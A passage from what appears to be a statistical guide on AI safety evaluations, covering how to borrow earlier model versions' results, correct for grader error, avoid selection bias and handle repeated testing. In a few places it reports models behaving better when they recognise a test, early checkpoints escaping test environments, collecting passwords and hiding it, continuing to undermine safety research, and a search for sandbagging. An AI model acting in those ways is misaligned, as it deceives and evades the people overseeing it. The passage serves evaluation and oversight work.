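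The balance changes when the data are uneven. Suppose that version A's failures all come from 15 prompts, as in the earlier example, and that a server fault deletes the responses to those prompts in one batch. The batch would then score 100. Used as an ordinary batch mean, it would raise the average, whereas a model with prompt terms would recognise that only the easy prompts were left. (Neither method helps if responses went missing because they were unsafe.)

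Hardy and colleagues' data are uneven in this way. They cover 29,923 attempts at nine benchmarks by 54 AI models with 13 agent programs, and most combinations are missing. Each benchmark had only two or three agent programs, too few to estimate their effects well, so the researchers also fitted one statistical model to all nine benchmarks. Simple averages could not separate the effects of AI model, agent program and benchmark in such data.

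Batch means are therefore the better default for one version with complete, equal batches. When evaluators need the full model, they can also calculate the batch-mean bound from the complete part of the data. If the two bounds differ by more than a few tenths of a point, they should find out which assumption or missing data caused the difference before relying on the higher bound.

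## Using results from earlier model versions

Suppose the developers of version A retrain it to refuse fewer harmless requests and call the result version B. Before the release decision, they have time for only two batches of four runs, which score 95 and 93. The average is 94, one point below version A's. Two batches give a poor estimate of the true mean, so the developers want to use version A's five batches too. How much they can rely on those batches depends on what they assume about the retraining.

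| Data behind the bound | Assumption about the change from A to B | Lower bound for B's long-run mean |
|---|---|---|
| B's two batches only | None | 87.7 |
| B's mean, with the batch-to-batch spread of both versions | Scores vary between sessions as much as before, but the mean may have moved by any amount | 91.8 |
| All seven batches as if from one model | The mean has not moved | 93.6 |

### Three calculations for version B

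Version B's two batch means have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the standard error of their average is 1.41/√2 = 1.00. With only two batches, the multiplier from the t distribution is 6.31, and the bound is 94 − 6.31 × 1.00 = 87.7.

The developers can estimate the spread better by combining data from both versions. The variance of the batch means is 2.5 for version A, with 4 degrees of freedom, and 2 for version B, with 1 degree of freedom. The average weighted by degrees of freedom is (4 × 2.5 + 1 × 2)/5 = 2.4. The standard error of version B's mean becomes √(2.4/2) = 1.10, and the multiplier for 5 degrees of freedom is 2.015. The bound rises 4 points to 91.8, without using version A's average. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* describes a Bayesian form of the same idea, the partial borrowing power prior, which uses old data only to estimate the quantities that the old and new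 data share.

Pooling all seven batches gives a mean of 94.7, a standard deviation of 1.50 and a standard error of 0.57. With a multiplier of 1.94, the bound is 93.6. This is slightly higher than the 93.5 from version A's data alone, even though the added version scored lower. The two new batches lower the mean by 0.3 points, but the extra data shrink the gap between the mean and the bound by 0.4.

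Borrowing version A's spread is safer than pooling the two versions' results. The reference model's scores suggested that much of the variation between sessions comes from the test, which retraining the model doesn't change. Version B's spread could still be larger if it is more sensitive to test conditions. If its batch means truly varied twice as much as version A's, the 95% bound would hold in roughly 85% of repetitions. Pooling is riskier because even a small difference in means can make the bound unreliable. If version B's true mean were 1 point below version A's, the pooled bound would hold only about three-quarters of the time, and if it were 2 points below, less than half the time. Either drop is consistent with the data, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 4.3.

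### Paired differences

If version A is still available, the developers can run it again next to version B. Suppose version A scores 96 and 94 in version B's two sessions, and version B scores 1 point lower each time. Version A's average over seven sessions is then 95.0, and subtracting 1 point gives an estimate of 94.0 for version B.

The estimate hasn't changed, but it is more precise because the random effects of the two sessions cancel out of the difference. Version A's seven batch means have a variance of 2.0, which contributes 2.0/7 = 0.29 to the variance of the estimate, and run noise in the comparison adds 0.12. The standard error is √(0.29 + 0.12) = 0.64, and with a multiplier of 1.94 the bound is 92.8. Eight extra runs of the old model raise the bound by a point. The calculation doesn't assume anything about how much the retraining changed the mean, but it does assume that a bad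 session lowers both versions' scores equally.

Results can also be paired prompt by prompt. Suppose that in one run of each version, version A fails 10 of the 200 prompts and version B fails 12, with 8 prompts failed by both. Then 2 prompts are failed only by version A and 4 only by version B. Each prompt's difference is 1, 0 or −1, and 194 of the 200 differences are zero. As an estimate for new prompts of the same kind, the average difference has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. If each version had answered its own random set of 200 prompts, the standard error would be 2.3 points.

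The list of prompts whose verdicts changed can matter more than the average score. If the retraining fixed ten copyright prompts and broke ten fraud prompts, the score would stay at 95. Some verdicts will change by chance, though. In the earlier example, ten of version A's prompts fail half the time, so two runs of the same model would disagree on about five of them. Six changed verdicts between versions would be unremarkable, but 20 would need an explanation. Repeated runs can show which changes are real. If version A handled a prompt safely in all 20 runs and version B failed it in all eight, the model's behavior on that prompt has almost certainly changed.

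### Giving old results a weight

Between ignoring version A's mean and pooling it fully, there is a range of compromises. Medical statisticians often use a power prior, which Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, define as

prior ∝ L(θ | old data)ᵃ × π₀(θ)

Here θ is the quantity of interest, such as the true mean score, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the old data for each possible value of θ. The term π₀ is the prior the analyst would have used without the old data. The weight a ranges from 0, which ignores the old data, to 1, which counts them as much as new data. For values in between, each old data point counts as roughly a fraction a of a new one, so a weight of 0.2 makes version A's five batches count as about one.

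The estimate for version B is the weighted average (5a × 95 + 2 × 94)/(5a + 2), and its standard error is √(2.4/(5a + 2)). The multiplier is fixed at 2.015 throughout the table.

| Weight on version A | Batches that A's five count as | Estimate for B | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 94.2 | 92.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 94.3 | 92.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

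(The last bound is 93.5 instead of 93.6 because this calculation measures the spread around each version's own mean.)

A weight of 0.5 has no obvious meaning, but Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) point out in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that, for normally distributed data, each fixed weight corresponds exactly to an assumed variance between data sets. Suppose the change in the mean from retraining has a standard deviation of δ points. The matching weight is v/(v + δ²), where v is the variance of version A's average, here 2.4/5 = 0.48. The weight is 0.32 if δ is 1 point, which gives a bound of 92.8, and falls to 0.11 if δ is 2 points.

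Under this translation, results from version A count as at most 2.4/δ² batches of version B, however many batches of A the developers collect. If δ is 1 point, the limit is 2.4 batches. A large archive of old results therefore can't replace a few new batches unless the versions hardly differ. With several old versions, developers can weight each one separately, discounting an early checkpoint more heavily than a recent one.

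The normalized power prior estimates the weight from the data by treating it as another unknown with its own prior. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen (2023) proved for a wide class of models that with enough data the weight goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but doesn't go to one if they agree perfectly. Pawel and colleagues found the same asymmetry. If every weight is equally likely at the start, the average weight is 0.5, and perfect agreement in unlimited data raises it only to 0.6. When the old data are limited, disagreement lowers the weight slowly. Even with perfectly precise new data, a gap of three standard errors of the old estimate leaves the weight only loosely concentrated around 0.1. Pawel and colleagues suggest that the weight is hard to learn because learning it depends on the number of data sets, and two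 are too few to estimate how much data sets vary.

Like shrinkage, a fixed weight can hide a real decline. If version B had scored 91 and 89, a weight of 0.5 would give a lower bound of 91.3, above both scores. One remedy is to mix an informative prior with a vague one, an approach Chen and colleagues describe in a more general form. Suppose the developers start with a 50% probability that version B resembles version A (δ of 1 point) and a 50% probability that it could be very different (δ of about 5 points). A score of 94 raises the probability of resemblance to 73%, so version A's data keep much of their influence, while a score of 90 lowers that probability to 5%, so the data lose nearly all their influence.

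As with other priors, developers should fix the weight or the mixture before they see version B's scores. *On the normalized power prior* (2020) describes the common practice of fixing a weight and then checking how the result changes as the weight varies between 0 and 1. The table above shows that check for version B. If the release threshold is 93, the model passes only with a weight of about 0.5 or more, so the decision depends on a belief about retraining rather than on version B's own results.

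### Taking the worst prior that fits

Engineers who assess software for nuclear plants and self-driving cars have a stricter approach called conservative Bayesian inference. A full prior gives a probability for every possible failure rate, which is more than anyone can justify. The assessor instead states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "80% sure that the failure rate is below 0.1%". The method then finds the prior that leads to the worst conclusion, out of all those that fit these beliefs.

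*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to a new system that is supposed to improve on an old one. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 0.1% of demands, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one. In the worst case, the 1% doubt about the old system and the 10% doubt about the new one don't overlap, so the probability that both statements are true is only 90% − 1% = 89%. The remaining 11% of the probability can be assigned to any failure rate, however high.

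Before anyone tests the new system, the worst-case prior puts this 11% on the system always failing. Clean tests soon rule that out. The worst-case prior then puts the 11% on a failure rate high enough to matter but low enough that the system could have passed the tests.

| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
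| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The rate never falls below 0.1%, because a system that is no worse than one that fails at most 0.1% of the time could still fail exactly 0.1% of the time. To get a lower rate, the assessor needs a stronger belief about the old system, such as a probability that it is perfect or a full distribution for its failure rate. A probability of perfection may be defensible for a simple shutdown program, but hardly for a language model.

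Littlewood and colleagues found that using the full distribution for the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new system can be too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good. In one example, the old system's rate averages about 0.1%. After 100,000 clean tests of the new system, this prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.0009%, while the worst case that fits the same beliefs is 0.0026%, about three times as high. The prior allows the new system to have any rate the old one could, including very high ones, which clean tests quickly rule out. In the worst case, the new system has improved just enough to plausibly pass the tests.

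The same reasoning works for version B's mean score. Version A's 97.5% lower bound is 95 − 2.78 × 0.71 = 93.0. If the developers can justify being 97.5% sure that retraining lowered the mean by at most 1 point, they can be at least 95% sure that version B's mean is at least 92.0, because the two 2.5% chances of error add up to at most 5%. (This treats version A's confidence bound as a belief.) This bound is barely higher than the 91.8 from version B's own scores with the borrowed spread. If the developers can only justify a limit of 3 points, the bound is 90.0, and version B's own data are more useful.

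Numbers like these are hard to justify. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which an assessor had quantified their confidence that a new system is no worse than the old one, and they chose the numbers in their own examples arbitrarily. For bug fixes, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, because programmers fix bugs more often than they make things worse.

### What caution costs in tests

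Using the worst prior can require many more tests. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many tests it takes to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands without failure. They did this for a uniform prior and for the worst prior that gives the same probabilities to only three ranges of failure rates.

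| Failures so far | Tests needed, uniform prior | Tests needed, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The tenfold difference when there are no failures comes from details in the uniform prior that nobody had justified. The comparison starts from a pessimistic assumption, because the three ranges put a 99.99% probability on failure rates above 1 in 10,000. Better evidence about the software would reduce the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular question. The worst prior for the average failure rate may not be the worst for the chance of completing the next 1,000 demands without a failure.

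These counts assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022) write in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that if an assessor doubts this assumption, a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than one with a few.

The rows with failures also apply to retraining. When a model fails a test, developers may train it on the failed prompt and restart the count. Salako and Muhammad cite an older result that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. With the uniform prior, a model that fails on its 1,000th test needs 8,229 more tests under this rule, compared with 4,602 if the count restarts. Developers who follow the rule keep all the evidence but get no credit for a fix that worked.

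An old version's clean record can lower confidence in a new version. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) describes a case in which confidence in a new car rose as the old car built up a clean record, then began to fall after about 500 million demands. The assessor had stated only an overall probability that the new car was no worse than the old one. The worst-case prior consistent with that statement assigned the remaining probability to the case where the old car was almost perfect and the new one just missed the required standard. A longer clean record made that case more likely.

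The effect disappears if the assessor can defend a stronger belief, that the new system is probably no worse however good the old one turns out to be. This is plausible when the new system is the old one plus an independent safety monitor, because the new system can then fail only where the old one failed. With a very long clean record for the old system, the worst-case confidence that the new one meets a required failure rate r is

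φ(1 − ε)ⁿ/(φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − r)ⁿ)

where φ is the probability that the change did no harm, ε is a lower rate that the old system may have achieved, and n is the number of clean tests of the new system. With φ at 90%, r at 0.1% and ε at 0.01%, it takes 830 clean tests to reach 95% confidence, whereas the exact binomial bound needs 2,995. With no new tests, the confidence is 90%, so the old record can never provide more assurance than the belief about the change.

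For language models, the closest match is a filter added to an unchanged model. A filter that can only block responses can't create a harmful one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes them as the same model with different safeguards, and Fable has additional ones for biology and cybersecurity. A low rate of harmful answers from Mythos in those fields would therefore be good evidence that Fable's rate is also low. Retraining doesn't meet the condition, because it can change the response to any prompt.

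### How much evidence survives retraining

One view is that retraining makes old results nearly worthless. Training adjusts weights that the model uses for every request, so an update meant to reduce unnecessary refusals could also make the model less likely to refuse requests for help with fraud. Unlike with ordinary software, developers have no list of changed lines to inspect. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues explain that standard statistical methods for "proven in use" evidence also give earlier results almost no weight after any change to a system or its environment. Even unchanged parts can fail in new conditions. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which engineers reused in Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that the new rocket would not place greater demands on it.

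The opposing view is that most updates are small and leave most behaviour intact, so discarding earlier results wastes good information. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues argue that repeating a full test programme for every new version of a self-driving car seems unaffordable, and that a short new test adds little to the evidence from years of safe driving.

Developers' results give both sides some support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 calls its performance on standard safety evaluations broadly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 5, but in longer conversations the new model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. The contrast is sharper for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of its system card, an audit with about 30 measures found improvements on almost all of them. But *Excerpts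 and notes on Mythos model card* quotes results from a test that started the model partway through an attempt to undermine safety research, where Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue.

Old evidence probably carries over better for averages than for particular behaviours. Gains and losses partly cancel in an average over 200 prompts, so giving moderate weight to version A's mean may be reasonable. A category in which failures would do serious harm needs fresh data, because gains in other categories don't offset a loss there. Evaluators are most tempted to reuse old results for rare failures, where each clean response lowers the upper bound on the failure rate. If version A gave 3,000 independent clean responses and version B only 500, pooling them lowers that bound from 0.60% to 0.09%. Almost all of that reduction depends on assuming that retraining did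 no harm.

The argument about waste also depends on the test. Collecting a new record for a car takes years, but a language model can answer 200 prompts again in one session. For automated tests, running new batches is usually a better use of effort than debating weights. Tests that need weeks of work by weapons experts are more like the car case, so some borrowing from earlier versions may be unavoidable.

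The two sides could settle much of their disagreement by measuring δ, the typical change between versions. A developer who has tested many successive versions in the same sessions can estimate δ for each category of prompt. The estimate is only useful for updates of the same kind, since a brief correction and a new training run may have very different effects.

### Picking the best of several versions

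Developers usually test more than one candidate. Suppose they train five equally safe versions, test each in one batch, and release the one with the highest score. If batch means have a standard deviation of 1.58 points, the highest of five independent scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations, or 1.8 points, above the true mean. The released version looks safer than it is because choosing the highest score favors versions whose scores were raised by noise.

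| Versions compared | Average excess of the highest score | How often the winner's 95% lower bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 95% |
| 2 | 0.9 points | 90% |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 77% |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 60% |
| 20 | 3.0 points | 36% |

(The last column assumes that the developers know the standard deviation. The bound for the winner holds only if none of the versions had a score lucky enough to break its own bound.)

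Real differences between versions reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the versions' true means have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-scoring of five will score about 2.2 points above the group's average, but only 0.6 points of that lead will reflect a real difference. Testing all five in the same session also makes the choice more reliable. If the versions are equally safe, only run noise then separates their scores, and the winner's lead from luck falls to about 0.5 points. The winner's score still includes any error the session added to all five.

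Retesting only the winner and calculating the bound from the new batches alone removes the selection bias. Including the original winning score would bring some of it back. If the true mean is 94, the winner of five will score about 95.8, and averaging that with two new batches gives about 94.6. If the developers used the 200 prompts to guide training as well as to choose the winner, the new test also needs new prompts.

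A test is no longer fresh once developers use its results to choose another version. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A developer who responds to each failure by submitting another equally unsafe version has a 64% chance of getting a pass within 20 attempts. Interpreting a pass therefore requires knowing how many versions were tested.

For dangerous capabilities, the highest score among several versions errs on the side of caution. The misleading choice there is the lowest.

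### What developers report about checkpoints

Developers test some models before training has finished, and these checkpoints can behave very differently from the released model. According to *Overview*, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview escaped from restricted test environments, collected passwords and covered up what they had done, and the final model did these things much less. Pooling the checkpoints' results with the final model's would have made the release look worse than it was. Pooling would have hidden the problem if a later training step had introduced it.

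Mixing checkpoints makes more sense for finding problems than for estimating a rate. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary, quotes Anthropic's description of a search for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained checkpoints, the final one, and a "helpful-only" one with little or no safety training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious cases and found no explicit sandbagging. Researchers also checked by hand the cases where scores had fallen sharply from earlier to later checkpoints. Finding no cases in 1,000 transcripts gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of explicit sandbagging, but only for the mixture. If a quarter of the transcripts came from the final checkpoint, the bound for that checkpoint alone would be 1.2%.

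Other cards carry conclusions over from one model to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 bases its overall conclusion partly on the finding that the model is no more capable than Anthropic's most capable model. If the developers have already accepted the risk from a stronger model, a weaker one with equally good safeguards adds little risk. This argument applies only to a model's capabilities, not to how it tends to behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 makes the same capability comparison, yet rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

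Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss a slow decline. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that results on election integrity were slightly lower than for Opus 5 but within the margin of error. One such result is no cause for concern, but if five successive releases each lost half a point, every comparison could stay within the margin while the total loss reached 2.5 points. A comparison with a fixed threshold or a much older version would reveal the decline.

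Outside testers may not receive the released model. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. For a capability test, this errs on the safe side, because the result would probably overstate what the released model can do. A test of whether the model behaves safely doesn't have this assurance, because later training could have made the model safer or less safe.

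## Reporting the summary and what it leaves out

The bounds for version A allow for differences between runs, sessions and prompts, but not for an error that is the same in every batch, such as a grader that is always too lenient. Adding more batches makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

### Errors that every batch shares

The 200 prompts may not match what users send. If the list has the right categories in the wrong proportions, evaluators can reweight the categories. In the earlier example, a model handled 98% of fraud requests and 90% of copyright requests safely, which averages 94% with equal weights. If nine in ten real requests were about fraud and the rest about copyright, the average would be 97.2%.

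Reweighting can't help with requests that the list leaves out. Suppose a tenth of real requests are attempts to trick the model out of its safeguards, and none of the 200 prompts test for this. If version A scores 95 on all other requests, its score in real use could be anywhere from 85.5 to 95.5, and only new prompts can narrow that range.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises half of the prompts in each batch and always handles those safely, but handles only 90% of the others safely. It will score about 95% in every batch, while its score in real use may be 90%. The between-batch variance will not show this gap because every batch is inflated by about the same amount. Evaluators can check for a gap by comparing the test score with the safe rate in real conversations, or on prompts written to look like them. Otherwise they have to state the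 assumption that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use.

### Correcting for the grader

Errors by the grader are easier to correct, because people can grade some of the same responses. The correction needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of safe responses that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of unsafe responses that it fails. If θ is the true safe share, the grader will report

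observed share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

θ = (observed share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose version A's grader passes 99% of safe responses and 20% of unsafe ones. The true safe share is then (0.95 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.99 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.75/0.79, or 94.9%. The score barely changes because, in every 100 responses, the grader wrongly fails about one safe response and wrongly passes about one unsafe one.

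If the grader passes 60% of unsafe responses, the true share of safe responses is 0.35/0.39, or 89.7%, and the model fails about twice as often as the grader reports. This grader would still match human labels on 93% of responses, because most responses are safe and it gets nearly all of those right. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a grader catches failures.

### The uncertainty of the grader check

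Evaluators only know the two error rates from a sample of responses that people have graded. If m₁ of those are safe and m₀ are unsafe, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

(variance of observed share + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Lee and colleagues calculate the first term as if all responses were independent. For version A, it should instead be calculated from the batch means, whose average has a standard error of 0.71. The values in the table hold if people graded 200 safe and 100 unsafe responses.

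| Unsafe responses that the grader passes | Corrected score | Lower bound if the error rates were exact | Lower bound with the grader check included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.9 | 93.0 | 92.7 |
| 60% | 89.7 | 85.9 | 85.0 |

Even when the error rates are known exactly, the bound for the better grader is below the 93.5 for the uncorrected score, because dividing by 0.79 enlarges the differences between batches as well as the score. The divisor for the weaker grader is 0.39, which more than doubles every error.

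For a model that is mostly safe, the check needs many safe responses. With the better grader, safe responses contribute about ten times as much variance as unsafe ones, despite being twice as numerous. If the grader actually passed 98% of safe responses instead of 99%, the corrected score would be 96.2.

Unsafe responses are harder to find. A random sample of 300 of version A's responses would contain only about 15. If the grader passed 3 of those 15, the true rate at which it passes unsafe responses could be as high as 44%, and the corrected score as low as 92.7. Sampling only from responses that the grader failed doesn't solve this, because it leaves out the unsafe responses that the grader passed. Evaluators can use unsafe responses from other models if the grader makes the same errors on them.

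Correcting an automated grader's scores isn't always more precise than using human grades alone. If people graded 300 of version A's responses drawn at random, the standard error would be about 1.5 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second. The corrected scores have standard errors of 1.3 and 2.8, so the human grades alone would be more precise in the second case, where the grader is weaker.

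Simulation is another way to include the check's uncertainty in the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. It agreed with human labels on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 others. The researchers redrew the papers and the two error rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results. The formula is safer for version A, because redrawing only five batches would make the interval too narrow.

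### When the grader's errors depend on the model

The correction assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the checked responses and the tested ones, although Lee and colleagues show that the mix of safe and unsafe responses may differ. Retraining the model can break this assumption. Suppose that the grader misses 20% of version A's unsafe responses but 60% of version B's, perhaps because version B phrases its answers more politely. Version B's observed score of 94 then corresponds to a true score of 87.2. Evaluators who reused version A's error rates would get 93.7 and report a drop of 1.3 points between the versions instead of 7.8.

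Fiedler (2026) found differences of this size in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a study of model graders on exam questions. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3. Sharing one grader check between models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

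Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval for the difference. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to justify sharing the check, for the same reason it isn't enough to justify pooling batches.

An alternative, PPI++, starts from human labels of the tested model's own responses. Suppose people mark 94.0% of a random sample of version A's responses safe, while the grader passes 94.7% of the same sample and 95.0% of all responses. In the simplest version, the estimate is 94.0 + (95.0 − 94.7) = 94.3%. The full method shrinks the adjustment when the grader is weak. In Fiedler's simulations, the coverage of its intervals stayed close to the intended level even with poor graders. However, each new model needs its own human labels.

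### The AI Security Institute's framework

The UK AI Security Institute's framework for assessing graders, which Dubois and colleagues published in July 2025, estimates model scores and grader differences in one regression. People and automated graders judge the same responses, and analysts can add terms for other influences, such as response length. According to the institute's summary, *LLM judges on trial*, the main advantage is that analysts can adapt the regression to many questions about a grader.

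The framework can also separate a grader's constant strictness from inconsistency. In one simulated example, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero, which suggests severe disagreement. Removing each grader's constant offset raised agreement substantially. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in strictness, which evaluators can correct for.

For safe-or-unsafe verdicts, though, evaluators need the grader's two error rates as well as a term for its overall strictness. The grader that passes 99% of safe and 20% of unsafe responses gives version A almost exactly the score that people would, so its strictness term would be near zero even though it misses a fifth of the failures.

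They should also set their own margin for a negligible difference. Dubois and colleagues mention a common default of about 0.18 in log-odds. At a score of 95, that is 0.9 points, which would lower version A's bound from 93.5 to 92.6.

### A report for version A

A reader should be able to tell from the report what the number refers to and recalculate it. The entries below use the invented grader check with the 20% error rate.

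| Item | Version A |
|---|---|
| Target question | What share of responses to these 200 prompts would the grader mark safe, averaged over many sessions? |
| Result | 95.0%, with a lower bound of 93.5% |
| Confidence level | 95%, one-sided |
| Data | 200 prompts, 5 batches of 4 runs, 4,000 responses |
| Variance components | Between batches 2.33 and between runs in a batch 0.67, in squared points; between prompts about 340 for a single response |
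| Grader check | 198 of 200 safe and 20 of 100 unsafe responses passed; corrected score 94.9%, lower bound 92.7% |
| Exclusions | None; no crashed or missing responses |
| Testing history | Five batches planned in advance; no earlier attempts |
| Assumptions | Batch means follow a bell curve; future sessions resemble these five; the grader's error rates are the same for version A as in the check; the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises the test |
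| Not covered | New prompts, attempts to trick the model, later versions |

Readers can use the variance components to calculate a bound for a different question. For example, someone planning ten batches of two runs can work out the standard error without the original data. A table of the 20 scores would be better still, because readers could also check for a trend.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by Princeton University researchers to draft US guidance on testing, also recommends reporting the variance on each task and the severity of failures. The variance would help show whether 200 failures are spread over every prompt or concentrated in 15, which would call for different action. Severity matters because the score counts a response with slightly careless medical advice the same as one with working instructions for a weapon.

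### Deciding against a threshold

Suppose a regulator requires a score of at least 93%. Version A passes if the requirement applies to the long-run mean, which has a lower bound of 93.5%. It fails if the requirement applies to the next batch, which has a lower bound of 91.3%. It also fails if the requirement applies to the share of responses that people would call safe, because the lower bound is 92.7% after correcting for grader error.

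Each of these answers is valid, so the rule has to specify the target before anyone tests the model. Otherwise, the developer can pick the long-run mean after seeing the results, and a critic can pick the next batch. The mean is the natural target when the concern is harm that accumulates over months of use, but the next-batch bound or a tolerance bound fits better when a single bad session could do serious damage.

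The choice also determines how high a model's average must be to pass. With version A's spread and five batches, the average must be at least 94.5 to pass on the long-run mean and 96.7 to pass on the next batch. It would have to be 98.4 if 90% of batches had to exceed 93.

Missing the requirement doesn't show that a model is unsafe. With five batches that vary as much as version A's, a model whose true mean is 95 will fail the test of the mean about a quarter of the time. Running more batches reduces these false alarms, but the developer has to plan the extra ones in advance.

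Evaluators can also adjust the threshold instead of correcting the score. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the requirement into the score a model exactly at the limit would get from the grader, then adds a margin for uncertainty. With the better grader, a model that is exactly 93% safe would score 0.93 × 99 + 0.07 × 20 = 93.5. The paper's formula treats responses as independent, which gives a pass mark of 94.8 for version A. Including the variance between batches raises the pass mark to 95.2. Version A scored 95, so it passes only if that variance is left out.

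### Testing until a pass

A 95% bound gives an unsafe model a 5% chance of passing by luck if the developer calculates it only once. Suppose version A's developers had instead checked the bound after every batch from the second onwards and planned to stop as soon as it exceeded 93.

| Batches so far | 95% bound | 98.75% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0 | 56.3 |
| 3 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| 4 | 93.2 | 91.7 |
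| 5 | 93.5 | 92.5 |

With ordinary bounds they would have stopped after the fourth batch and reported a pass. Four checks give a model that is just below the limit up to four chances to pass, so the risk of a false pass could be as high as 20%. (It is usually lower, because the checks share data.)

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of checks. Four checks with a total error of 5% get 1.25% each, so the developers should use 98.75% bounds. With these bounds, Version A doesn't pass at any check. Planning fewer checks makes the correction smaller. If the developers had planned only two, the bound after five batches would be 93.04, which just passes.

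Each extra check for significance raises the chance of a false finding. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a comparison of two groups of pupils with no real difference between them. Checking 100 times at the usual 5% level, and stopping at the first significant result, produced a false finding in 37.6% of studies. Methods designed for continuous checking kept the rate near 2%. These methods require stronger evidence throughout, so they can take longer to detect a real effect. One detected a real effect in 48% of studies by 400 pupils per group and in 92% by 1,000.

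Extending a test after a disappointing result causes the same problem, even if nobody planned to. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that longer tests of an automated car give a substandard system another chance to pass by luck. Switching methods after a failure also causes the problem. In simulated drug comparisons in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), two tests each had an error rate near 5%, but using the second whenever the first failed pushed the combined rate above 5%.

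A developer who keeps releasing versions can't divide the error by the number of tests, because nobody knows how many there will be. A stricter fixed level only delays the problem. If 100 successive versions are each just below the limit and have a 0.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. One solution is to allow an error of 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second, 0.625% for the third, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The later tests become very demanding, so the developer may prefer to start a new series each year and say that the 5% applies to that year.

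### Many categories at once

Safety tests often give separate scores for fraud, weapons, self-harm and other categories. With 20 categories and a separate 95% bound for each, on average one of the bounds will be too high.

Whether this needs a correction depends on the decision. If a model must pass every category, an unsafe model can be approved only if it passes a category in which it is unsafe. The chance of that is at most 5%, so ordinary 95% bounds are enough. The correction is necessary when the developer reports all 20 bounds as jointly reliable, or when passing any one category brings a benefit, such as permission to offer the model for that use.

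For 20 bounds to be jointly reliable, the Bonferroni correction requires 99.75% confidence in each. With few batches, this pushes the bounds much further below their means. Even for ten categories, the multiplier with five batches rises from 2.13 to 4.60, which more than doubles the distance between each bound and its mean.

Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's for deciding which categories pass. The analyst calculates a p-value for each category, the chance of a result at least this good if the model were exactly at the limit, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four categories, the smallest must be at most 0.05/4, the next at most 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05. Categories pass in that order until a p-value exceeds its threshold, and the rest don't pass. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2. Under Bonferroni, only the first category passes, because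 the threshold is 0.0125 for all four. Under Holm, the first two pass, because 0.015 is below 0.0167 but 0.03 is above 0.025.

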